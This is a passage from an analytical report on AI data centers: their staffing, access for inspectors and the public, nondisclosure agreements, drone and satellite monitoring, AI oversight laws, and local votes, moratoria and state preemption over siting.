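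If the guess is right, one technician could cover the work that five do now. If Meta also built five times as many data centers, it would need as many of these technicians as before, even though the number of people per server would have fallen by 80%. A company that is growing fast can automate heavily without dismissing anyone, so a lack of layoffs would not prove that the robots had failed.

Meta's reply to the reports doesn't rule this out. Its spokesperson Francis Brennan said that America was in an infrastructure boom with a shortage of skilled workers, and that "we need more workers, not fewer". The company has started programs to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers every year. It could easily need all of them to build and equip new sites while needing fewer technicians to swap cables in the finished ones.

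### How many people does a site employ?

A typical data center supports fewer than 200 local jobs, according to a US Chamber of Commerce figure cited in *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center* (Goldman and Rapp, 2026). The workers include technicians, facilities staff and security guards. A car plant, by comparison, might create thousands of lasting jobs.

The contrast is sharper when jobs are measured against investment. A data center that cost $2 billion and employed 200 people would provide 100 jobs per billion dollars. A car plant with 2,000 workers would have to cost $20 billion to match that ratio. These figures are hypothetical, but AI data centers do cost billions, and much of the money goes on chips at $25,000 to $40,000 each, which create few jobs in the town where they are installed.

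Jobs per megawatt are harder to estimate because new AI campuses are much larger than earlier data centers. A one-gigawatt campus with 200 employees would have one for every five megawatts, which is enough to power about 40 GB300 racks, not counting cooling. But the Chamber's figure describes a typical data center, and a campus with many buildings may well employ more people. With 1,000 employees, it would have one per megawatt. Either workforce would be small for a campus that size, but the campus would still employ hundreds of people.

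Permanent employees are also only some of the people who work at a data center. Goldman and Rapp report that construction can employ thousands of people for many months, and that some experts consider an AI data center never really finished. Developers plan to build the largest campuses in phases over decades, and owners of older sites have to refit them for new equipment. A campus with a small permanent staff could therefore still bring in electricians and builders regularly. These workers would have good reason to know what the buildings contain, although most would leave when their contracts ended.

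### Have the people left or only moved?

Some jobs have disappeared rather than moved elsewhere. At Yamazaki's plant, nobody in another town took over the work of the night shift or of the other workers a conventional plant would have employed. AOL sharply cut its data center staff at about the time it opened its unmanned site, according to Data Center Knowledge. Some of the work those employees did may have been unnecessary anyway, since the company had found and retired thousands of servers that did nothing useful.

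Other jobs moved. HP planned for administrators to work remotely, and AOL planned for outside vendors to do the repairs. In Meta's trials so far, some people have the new task of watching a robot do the old one, and the robot is slow.

These moves complicate the second premise of the argument about buildings, that sites designed for machines need fewer people. The premise holds up well if one counts people per server or per lathe, but it is weaker as a claim about who the site depends on. When a data center administrator moves to another state and works remotely, the nearby town has in effect lost that person, who no longer votes there or talks to the neighbors, but the owner still can't run the site without them.

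A contract technician who visits once a month sees the inside of the hall, unlike the remote administrator, but may work for a company that serves a dozen other sites and know little about what any of them does. An owner's payroll would not include contractors, and AOL's would have shown nobody stationed at its new data center. A better count would include everyone whose absence for a month would shut the site down, wherever they work and whoever pays them.

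## Who can enter a data center or find out what happens inside?

In the United States, most outsiders with a legal right to enter a data center are inspectors who enforce rules on fire and workplace safety, construction, wiring and air pollution. These rules apply to many kinds of buildings and have little to do with AI.

### Inspectors and warrants

The details vary by state and city, but each kind of inspector looks at something different:

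| Inspector | What the inspector can examine |
|---|---|
| Fire | Exits, alarms, sprinklers, stored fuel and batteries |
| Building | Whether the structure matches its approved plans and is safe to occupy |
| Electrical | Wiring, switchgear and the connections to backup generators |
| Air quality | Turbines and generators, their permits and their emission records |
| Workplace safety | Noise, heat, dangerous equipment and injury records; the inspector can also question workers in private |

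If an owner refuses entry, the inspector usually needs a warrant from a judge. In a leading case, *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction of an owner who had refused to let a fire inspector without a warrant into his locked commercial warehouse. The Court applied the same rule to OSHA's workplace inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978).

An inspection warrant is much easier to get than a criminal search warrant. The inspector doesn't need evidence that this particular owner broke a rule, and can instead show that the building was selected under a neutral plan, such as a schedule for checking every warehouse in a district. Inspectors don't need a warrant if the owner consents or the building is on fire.

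A few "closely regulated" industries have to accept inspections without a warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that it had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It declined to add hotels, because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public. A government that wanted surprise inspections of AI data centers would probably have to persuade judges that these buildings pose such a risk.

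Removing the staff from a data center would seriously weaken only one of the five kinds of inspection, OSHA's. OSHA inspectors may search the work areas of places that employ people. In a building where nobody works, they would have little to inspect and no employee to question until a repair crew arrived. But a fire inspector can visit an unoccupied warehouse, and could visit an unoccupied data center on the same terms. American inspection law therefore only modestly supports the third premise of the argument about buildings, that fewer people on a site means less inspection.

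### What officials agree not to tell residents

Residents have no right to enter a data center, so they usually have to ask someone who knows what happens inside. In November 2025 Abigail Whittington heard that a data center might be coming to Shreveport, Louisiana, and asked the mayor and several state legislators about it. None gave her an answer. According to Type Investigations (2026), they had all signed nondisclosure agreements, contracts to keep information secret.

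The best count of these agreements comes from Virginia, where the sociologist Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby looked at 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center. Of these, 25 had NDAs, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Economic Development*. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) describes the 31 as projects rather than localities, but AI Now cites the researchers' own article, and the Sun-Gazette (2026) also counts governments.

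Virginia may not be typical. Bonds told the Sun-Gazette it was a good thing that so many Pennsylvania municipalities had not signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). Through public-records requests, Spotlight PA (2026) found at least eight NDAs signed by township, county and state officials in Pennsylvania. In Wisconsin, developers kept four of seven major projects under NDAs, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026).

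NDAs matter most before a project wins approval, because they delay residents' chance to object. Some Wisconsin officials knew about projects more than a year in advance. In Farmington, Minnesota, the public learned of a data center only after an application had reached the city council, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives. This secrecy starts before the building exists, so automation inside the building can't cause it.

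Companies and officials who sign NDAs say they need them to protect corporate secrets and negotiate freely. These concerns are reasonable, since a competitor that learned of a planned site could bid for the same land or electricity. But Bonds and Newby, who accept that officials should protect proprietary information, write in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* (FXBG Advance) that the contracts often cover any discussion, negotiation or proposal between the two sides. The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), an advocacy group, objects that the agreements keep many details of the deals from the public. Developers can also give a project a code name so that documents naming it don't reveal the company behind it.

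Officials may keep withholding information after they approve a deal. Google paid $14 million for 312 acres in Botetourt County, Virginia, and the regional water authority approved two agreements to supply the site. When the Roanoke Rambler, a local news outlet, asked for the contracts, the authority blacked out how much water the data center would use. WVTF (2026), a public radio station, reports that the authority called the figure proprietary and cited a nondisclosure agreement, and that the Rambler sued the authority. Public-records laws commonly exempt trade secrets, so the dispute is partly about whether a company's use of a public water supply counts as a trade secret.

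European officials collect more information but don't publish most of it site by site. The EU requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year. Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, which set up the reporting scheme, officials keep each site's figures confidential and publish only combined ones. A resident can therefore learn roughly how much electricity a country's data centers use, but not how much the nearest one uses.

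American attempts to limit NDAs have mostly stalled. By August 21, 2026, lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills to ban them for large data centers, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure. Miller (2026), in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, attributes this to opposition from business groups. In August, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned NDAs for agencies he oversees, but the ban does not cover the townships and counties that signed some of the agreements Spotlight PA found.

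North Dakota legislators considered a narrower rule in September 2026. News From The States reports that an amendment to their bill would let agencies sign NDAs only to protect information that state law already makes confidential, such as trade secrets. Florida addressed the lack of information more directly. According to Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026), a state research office must study how data centers are built and run, and report by July 2027.

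### Photographing xAI's turbines

Outsiders can sometimes find out what a company or an official won't tell them, because a site that uses hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide from a camera. In June 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, announced a supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, later named Colossus 1. The company soon began installing gas turbines to power the site. That August, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) asked the county health department for the turbines' permits, and the department had none.

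According to SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. In April, SELC had the site photographed from the air and counted 35. The mayor replied that only 15 were running, so SELC arranged a second flight, this time with a thermal camera. The images showed more than 30 turbines running.

SELC is a party to the dispute, but anyone can check a turbine count against a photograph. The effect of the photographs is harder to judge. SELC says xAI removed the unpermitted turbines after the group threatened to sue in June 2025. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* says instead that xAI had needed them only until the site had a grid connection. Both explanations could be true. In July the county approved a permit for 15 turbines.

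The company then parked 27 turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data center, Colossus 2. Evan Simon, a reporter at the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight, flew a thermal drone there in January 2026. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 unpermitted turbines were running, and that public records showed 18 had run since November.

Simon told Gillies in *Inside the reporting* that the flight took months to prepare. It required a drone license and a legal place to take off. A nearby park didn't work because airspace rules kept the drone too low to see over the trees, so Simon flew from the backyard of a resident across the street. Fences and trees had kept even that resident from getting a good look at the plant. Three experts examined the images before Floodlight published the count.

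The images also give a rough idea of how much electricity the site was generating. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* lists the whole array's capacity as nearly 500 megawatts. If the turbines were all the same size, 15 of them could supply about 275 megawatts, enough for about 2,300 of Nvidia's GB300 racks, not counting cooling.

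In Southaven, though, the regulators already knew about the turbines because xAI's consultants had told them by email. Mississippi's environmental agency held that turbines on trailers were mobile and therefore exempt from permits, and it maintained this even after the federal Environmental Protection Agency said in January 2026 that such turbines needed permits. *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the state approved 41 turbines at the site in March, a week after an xAI official discussed the project at the White House. The Memphis photographs had contradicted a false claim about how many turbines were running, but the dispute in Southaven was over what the law required, which images could not settle.

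A federal court may settle the dispute over xAI's turbines. The Clean Air Act allows private groups to sue polluters, and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April 2026. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case and rejected the argument that the turbines were mobile. Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, reports that the court affirmed the NAACP's right to sue. *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the ruling does not decide whether xAI broke the law. About two weeks before the ruling, the same court had turned down a Justice Department request to end the case.

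Lawsuits like this can also give outsiders access to a site. In the discovery stage of a federal case, plaintiffs can demand documents from the other side and ask to inspect its property. A neighborhood group that otherwise has no right to enter could gain access this way, but only for matters relevant to its claims. In a pollution case, that would mean the turbines and perhaps the demand for the power they supply.

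### Estimating computing power from satellite images

The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images to estimate how much computing a site can do, including sites in China that its researchers could hardly expect to tour. In November 2026 Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied this method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The estimate combines what the images show with information about Huawei's business:

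1. **Cooling.** The number, type and size of the visible cooling units indicate how much heat they can remove, and so how much power the computers can use. Four buildings with dense cooling came to 286 megawatts.
2. **Activity.** Vapor above the cooling towers suggests that a building is running. So do colored "ghosts" around the fans, which appear when the blades turn while the satellite is taking its picture. Three of the four buildings seemed to be in use.
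3. **Chips.** Estimates of Huawei's sales indicate which chips it had available, assuming four months between sale and use. The result was about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones.
4. **Conversion.** The estimate expresses total computing power in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. A 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100, so the campus had the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also scales its figures down to match the area's racks, which are reportedly about 76% full. This leaves 170 megawatts for the three running buildings.

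All these assumptions make the result uncertain, and Cottier and Bye give a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. They estimate that Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Another list from Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100s, which would lower that figure to 5.5%. Even at the top of the confidence interval, Horinger would have no more than about an eighth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

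Such estimates also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The method works only if the cooling equipment is visible. Microsoft's undersea capsule, which used the surrounding water for cooling, would have had no cooling towers to count.

### Inspecting a building and inspecting computation

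An inspector who walked through Horinger could replace several of Epoch AI's guesses with counts. They would see racks, power meters and cooling pipes, and could read the chips' model numbers, but would learn almost nothing about what the AI was doing.

Even knowing the type of server wouldn't help an observer much in working out what it is used for. Cottier and Bye cite Huawei documents indicating that Horinger has servers designed both for training large models and for inference, which means running a finished model. The same hall could be used to train a new model, answer homework questions or run thousands of AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks with little human direction. Those agents might be booking flights or hacking a bank. The racks would look much the same in each case because the differences are in the software and data.

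A visitor might not even learn whose AI runs in a data center. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, warns that a supercomputer's location doesn't show who uses it. For example, xAI announced Colossus 1 as the machine that would train its chatbot, Grok, but Epoch AI now lists xAI's rival Anthropic as the site's user.

Officials could learn a great deal about an AI model without visiting the data center that houses it, because developers can let them test the model over the internet and give them copies of its records. A town with the right to inspect every room of the data center could still know nothing about the AI inside.

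Physical inspection is still useful for checking some of a company's claims about its computing. Inspectors in a data center can count the company's chips, which they can't do by testing its model over the internet. Kate Crawford told Harvard Design Magazine about leaked US plans to license the export of American chips. A foreign buyer would need a license for as few as 1,000 chips and a government agreement for more than 100,000. At 200,000, US officials could inspect the site. The plan would cover only American chips, so it would exclude the Huawei chips in Horinger. Proposals for AI treaties also include inspections.

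The argument about buildings fails to distinguish inspecting a data center from inspecting the AI it runs. Closing a data center to outsiders mostly keeps them from learning about its pollution, safety, energy use and equipment. To learn what the AI does, they need access to the model and its records, which a developer can refuse just as easily when the building is full of workers.

### What AI laws let officials examine

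Recent AI laws deal with the companies that develop models more than with the buildings where the models run. They differ in whether officials can test a model themselves or have to rely on what its developer reports:

| Law | What officials or auditors get | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents on request and the power to test general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
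| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers | Audits from 2028 |
| SAFE AI Act, US Congress | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft |

The European Commission has the most direct access of any authority in the table. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluation doesn't require a visit to a data center, because the Commission can ask the developer for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

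California and New York rely more on what developers report about themselves. Companies describe their plans for handling severe risks in safety frameworks and what has already gone wrong in incident reports, but officials who read these documents still can't see for themselves what a model does. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, so residents may learn no more about a failure inside a model than Botetourt County's residents learned from the blacked-out water contracts.

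Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI (the most capable models), according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits will reveal more if auditors can run their own tests and read internal records than if they can only compare the company's documents with its promises.

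The SAFE AI Act would go furthest by putting government evaluators inside the companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) notes that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. An evaluator who worked there every day could notice what a company had left out of a report and ask the people who built the model about it. For that purpose, working among the researchers would be more useful than having access to the server hall.

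Whistleblowers are also more likely to come from the research offices than from the data center. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but a technician who replaces cables may not know what the servers are running. An owner could replace every technician with a robot and lose very few people who could report on a model's behavior, far fewer than if it replaced the researchers with AI agents.

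## Can a community still refuse a data center?

Residents can often stop a data center before construction starts. In most of the United States, a developer needs several permissions to build something that large, and any of them can be refused.

### Where a project needs permission

A large project usually depends on four kinds of decision:

1. Zoning. A local map sets out what owners may build on each piece of land. If it already permits data centers, the owner can build "by right", which means that officials only check the plans against written rules. Otherwise the owner has to ask the city council or county board to rezone the land.
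2. Special permits. Some zoning codes allow a data center only if officials approve it individually after a public hearing. They can refuse, or attach conditions on matters such as noise.
3. Public money. Many developers ask for tax breaks, bonds or help with roads and pipes, and elected officials can say no.
4. Utilities. The site needs electricity and usually water. State utility commissions hold hearings on questions such as who pays for new power lines. Residents can testify, but the commissioners decide.

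Officials can change these rules as well as apply them. Urbano's *Weekly Briefing* (2026) reports that Prince William County, Virginia, moved in September to end by-right construction of data centers. The U.S. House has passed a bill that would require state utility regulators to consider charging data centers for the cost of their electricity, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026).

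A moratorium is a temporary ban on accepting or approving applications, so it stops the process early. In Edmond, Oklahoma, the city council voted 5–0 in November to keep refusing rezoning and building applications for data centers until June 30, 2027.

Voters in many places can also act directly. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy, an initiative proposes a new rule, while a referendum lets voters veto a decision lawmakers have already made. Both usually start with a petition.

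### From petition to vote

Petitions often fail before anyone votes. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, a page in an online encyclopedia of American politics, describes several examples from early in the year. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents of a rezoning collected about 2,800 signatures but needed about 5,000. Opponents in Marana, Arizona, also submitted about 2,800, but the town clerk ruled them invalid because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge decided that the city's tax incentives for a data center could not be put to a referendum.

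In Port Washington, Wisconsin, a residents' group called Great Lakes Neighbors United objected to tax increment financing, in which a city pays for things like roads and pipes up front and recovers the money from the extra property tax that a development brings in. The group proposed requiring voter approval for any district financed this way that was worth, or cost, more than about $10 million. According to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026), it collected about 1,000 signatures to put the proposal on the April 7 ballot. Voters passed it by 2,710 to 1,371.

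The result binds the council but doesn't ban data centers. Developers in Port Washington now need voters to approve a large tax district, but they don't need a vote if they can pay for the roads and pipes themselves.

### 46 wins for opponents, and what they won

Port Washington voted early in a very good year for opponents of data centers. By November 13, American voters had decided 47 measures on them, and 46 of the results limited development (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota.

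Clarksville, Arkansas, added two more exceptions on December 1, bringing the count to 46 of 49. In July, the city council had passed two ordinances agreeing to issue bonds for a data center owned by Serverfarm, lease the project to two companies and accept payments from them in place of taxes. Residents gathered 425 signatures against each ordinance, but voters upheld both, which lets the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*).

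The Clarksville vote came too late to decide whether the data center would be built. Builders were already at work, and Platt's *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (2026) notes that opposition began only after developers started clearing trees. A "no" vote might have made the project more expensive, but it would not have revoked permission to build.

Two more votes are due this month. On December 8, Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium that would cover data centers as small as 2,500 square feet, about the size of a large house. On December 15, Mandan, North Dakota, votes on whether to ban data centers of 25 megawatts or more, enough to run about 200 of Nvidia's GB300 racks, not counting cooling.

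The total of 46 combines measures with very different effects:

| Kind of measure | What opponents get if they win |
|---|---|
| Ban | No data centers, or none above a certain size, until someone repeals the ban |
| Moratorium | No new applications or approvals for a fixed period |
| Voter approval | Another vote when a project comes along |
| Referendum on a rezoning | The end of one decision about one site |
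| Advisory question | A statement of opinion that officials can ignore |

*Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) lists limits on energy use and advisory questions among the measures that passed on November 3. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) therefore overstates the results when it says that voters banned data centers or halted all planned ones everywhere except Harwood.

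The places that voted were also unusual. By Mahoney's account, citizens started more than half of the November measures, which means many of these towns already had an organized opposition. The results suggest that opponents who get a question onto the ballot nearly always win, but not that 94% of all proposed data centers would lose a local vote.

### Moratoria and state pauses

Elected officials have blocked data centers in far more places than voters have. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) counted over 300 local bans and moratoria between 2023 and late June 2026, most of them from 2026. By October, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (Denver7, 2026) counted nearly 500 towns, cities and counties that had paused them. If the two counts used similar definitions, well over 100 communities banned or paused data centers in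 a little more than three months.

Most of these measures are temporary, typically lasting a few months to a year, though Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban in September. Hill County, Texas, passed a one-year moratorium after hours of critical testimony, according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). In Memphis, where xAI built Colossus 1, the council split 6–6 on an 18-month pause, then passed a 135-day pause 7–5. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" in November, though it had no applications for one.

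Two state governments have gone further. On July 14, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that the pause lasts until officials finish a study of the industry's effects, which Hochul expects to take about a year, though the order sets no deadline. The order exempts data centers used mainly for purposes such as medical care and education. It does not affect local permits, so a town can keep processing an application while the state permits are paused.

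Texas used the electricity grid instead. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told state regulators and the grid operator to audit every data center waiting for a connection before approving any more. Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) warns that projects that fail to comply will not get a connection. The queue held more than 1,800 projects of all kinds, and Abbott said data centers made up about 90% of the new power requests. Developers had requested over 474 gigawatts in total, more than five times the grid's record demand, according to the Texas Tribune. They will probably never build most of that capacity, which is one reason to audit the queue.

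The audit also collects information that residents elsewhere have struggled to get. Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* says the audit covers tax incentives, water sources, effects on the community and ownership. It does not affect data centers already running.

### How much building have the refusals stopped?

Local refusals have stopped very little so far. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked projects one by one in October and found about 21 gigawatts of planned data centers in areas with moratoria. Only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to face delays. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explains that most moratoria don't cover the project's site, permit or timeline. For example, a pause on new applications doesn't affect a developer who already has approval.

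SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027, so 2.3 gigawatts is about three weeks of growth at that rate. The 2.3-gigawatt figure excludes a separate pause by Texas's environmental regulator. It also excludes projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition, since an audit can only count known projects. These unproposed projects may matter more in future, as Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments adopting restrictions before any developer arrives.

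Higher estimates of lost projects often include delays that have nothing to do with residents. More than a quarter of the 110 data centers due to open in 2025 were late, but *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reported only nine cancellations as of February in the database of the firm that counted the late openings. Another widely repeated claim was that half of the American capacity due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traced it to an article about a shortage of Chinese electrical parts.

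### What residents object to

Local opposition is broad. In March, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71% of adults were against an AI data center in their area, compared with 53% against a nuclear plant. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed about 3,200 people and got a similar result. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* asked the question twice, months apart:

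| Survey | When (2026) | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | February–March | 49% | 21% |
| Gallup | March | 71% | 27% |
| University of Virginia | Published in June | About 65% | Under 20% |
| Annenberg | June–July | 61% | 14% |

Annenberg's figures are probably lower than Gallup's partly because its question let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data center. A quarter of respondents chose that answer in the summer. The change between Annenberg's two surveys is therefore more informative than the gap between Annenberg and Gallup.

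When Gallup asked opponents to explain their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five cited quality of life, such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share cited costs, such as higher utility bills. Costs rank higher when pollsters list them as an option. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 58.8% said they would consider energy or water prices if someone proposed a data center nearby.

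Secrecy has angered residents in places where officials signed nondisclosure agreements, although it isn't among Gallup's main categories. One of the groups that sued over the Marana petition calls itself Marana Citizens for Ethical and Transparent Government.

AI itself comes up less often. Gallup mentions it last, as the reason for most of the opposition outside its other categories. But people seem to give it some weight when prompted. The University of Virginia asked about five possible influences, including AI development, and close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said all five had affected their view.

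Annenberg's results are the best evidence that most people are judging the building itself rather than AI. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in about four months, while the share of people expecting AI to harm the country barely changed. Heavy AI users had a better opinion of the technology than people who never used it, but 60% of heavy users opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of nonusers.

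### The case for saying yes

In Gallup's survey, 55% of data center supporters mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue. Among adults overall, Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas* found that more people thought data centers were mostly good than mostly bad for local jobs (25% to 15%) and local tax revenue (23% to 12%).

Tax revenue is arguably a better reason than jobs to accept a data center. A finished data center employs few people for its cost, but its expensive equipment can bring in a lot of property tax. Fortune (2025) reports that supporters say the projects bring overdue growth and revenue to stagnant regions. How much a town receives depends on what its officials gave away to attract the project, so votes on bonds and tax districts matter.

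The Trump administration wants data centers built quickly so that the United States wins the AI race, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). Even someone who accepts that goal can see why a town might refuse a data center. The whole country would share the benefit, but the noise would stay in the town, and each town can hope that another will take it instead. The strongest argument for letting a higher level of government overrule towns is that if they all reason this way, the country won't get the data centers it may need.

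### Has local control already gone?

These votes are strong evidence against the claim that communities have already lost control over machine-run sites. According to the third premise of the argument about buildings, communities have less leverage over a site with few workers. But before construction, a town may find it easier to refuse a site that would bring few jobs. None of the surveys tested that explanation directly, but opposition by 71% of adults makes it unlikely that people have become resigned to these buildings.

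Voters can block a data center whether or not its owner needs their labor. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, explicit alignment is working here with little help from implicit alignment. Politicians also have reason to listen, because 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll that Whalen cites called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

But most of this power ends once a data center opens. American zoning law generally lets an existing lawful use continue after the rules change, so the Memphis moratorium won't remove Colossus 1. Residents also need to hear about a project in time, and in Clarksville many apparently didn't. Even a timely refusal may not be final, because states can override local rules and developers can sue.

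Tax revenue could weaken local control more gradually. A town that pays for its schools with data center taxes may find it hard to refuse the next expansion, much as a government that relies on oil revenue is less responsive to its citizens. That hasn't happened everywhere. Prince William County already had many data centers when it moved to make new ones harder to build.

### Is a veto over land any control over AI?

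The best case for "yes" starts with AI's need for land and power to run its computers. Few people can influence how a company trains a model, but a county board can refuse it a site. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* argues that successful restrictions could substantially affect AI capacity. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, expect slower building to push developers toward more useful applications, although they put more weight on investors' doubts about revenue than on regulation. Some people also want a pause for safety reasons. Tageblatt's *Was für eine Atempause beim Bau von Rechenzentren spricht* (2026), a commentary in favor of one, opens with a mathematics professor who took a year off to work on AI safety.

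The best case for "no" is that a refusal affects where a model runs but not what it does. A developer who loses in one county can try the next, and users of the model will never notice. A veto also gives residents no information about the AI and no way to change it after the data center opens.

A developer could respond to residents' objections by paying for all its electricity, recycling its water, quieting its fans and offering money to everyone nearby, all without changing the AI inside. The University of Virginia asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22% would want more than $1 million. If people meant what they said, a $10,000 rebate would win over about half of them and raise support from under 20% to nearly 60%. The researchers estimate that this would cost $240 million in a median-sized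 county, which is 3% of the $8 billion that one developer planned to spend on a campus in Janesville, Wisconsin.

The "no" side has the stronger argument at the local level. A town can block a building, but that doesn't let it oversee AI, and a three-week delay in growth is short. A town would also have trouble using its veto to bargain over AI, because conditions on a zoning permit generally have to concern the land and its effects on neighbors. A council that demanded safety tests for a model would probably lose in court.

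States are in a stronger position because a developer can't escape them by moving to the next county. A long pause in several large states could slow AI development noticeably, though it wouldn't show what the models were doing. A state can also require disclosures that a town can't easily enforce. Texas already asks who owns each data center in its queue, and it could presumably ask what the computers will be used for.

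## How do projects get built where local government cannot stop them?

American towns and counties get their zoning powers from their state, so the state can take those powers away. Lawyers call it preemption when a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one. A developer may not need preemption, because it can also sue the town, build on land the town doesn't govern, or generate its own electricity instead of getting it from a utility.

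### West Virginia's 14-day certificate

In 2025 West Virginia's legislature passed House Bill 2014 to attract data centers and microgrids, which are small power systems that can run apart from the main grid. The law applies to any data center that opens on or after July 1, 2025 and has at least 90 megawatts of computing equipment, enough power for 750 of Nvidia's GB300 racks. The developer notifies the state that its project qualifies, and according to the State of West Virginia's *High Impact Data Center Program* (2025), the state certifies it within 14 days.

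Counties and cities then lose nearly all their say over the site. *West Virginia Code §5B-2-21B* exempts the site from local rules on zoning, noise and lighting, and from local building permits, inspections and licenses. The developer still has to follow the state building code, but the county can't send its own inspector to check.

This law closes a building to local inspectors far more thoroughly than automation does. It also restricts what the public can find out. The state's Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover information that a company marks as confidential when giving it to the state, so the company makes the first decision about what stays secret.

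*West Virginia's New Data Center Law Takes Money and Power* (2025), a fact sheet against the law from the West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy, objects that the state, rather than the counties, gets most of the property tax from these data centers. For many towns, that tax is the best reason to accept a data center.

Residents can still fight the permits that the state itself issues. While legislators were still working on the bill, a Tucker County woman learned about a proposed gas plant for a data center from a public notice in her newspaper, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. The state approved the plant's air permit, and by November 2025 that approval faced an appeal, according to The Intelligencer (2025).

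Attempts to give some power back to communities have failed so far. In February, the House of Delegates voted down two amendments that residents near proposed sites had often asked for (Coyne, 2026, *WV House passes new data center development rules without local control*). In August, Governor Patrick Morrisey and legislative leaders announced seven principles for the program, including protections for water and electricity customers (News and Sentinel, 2026, *WV leaders pledge ratepayer and water protections in new data center principles*). But some of the main principles are not backed by law, according to *Morrisey's data center plan promises communities a voice in the process* (Johnson, 2026).

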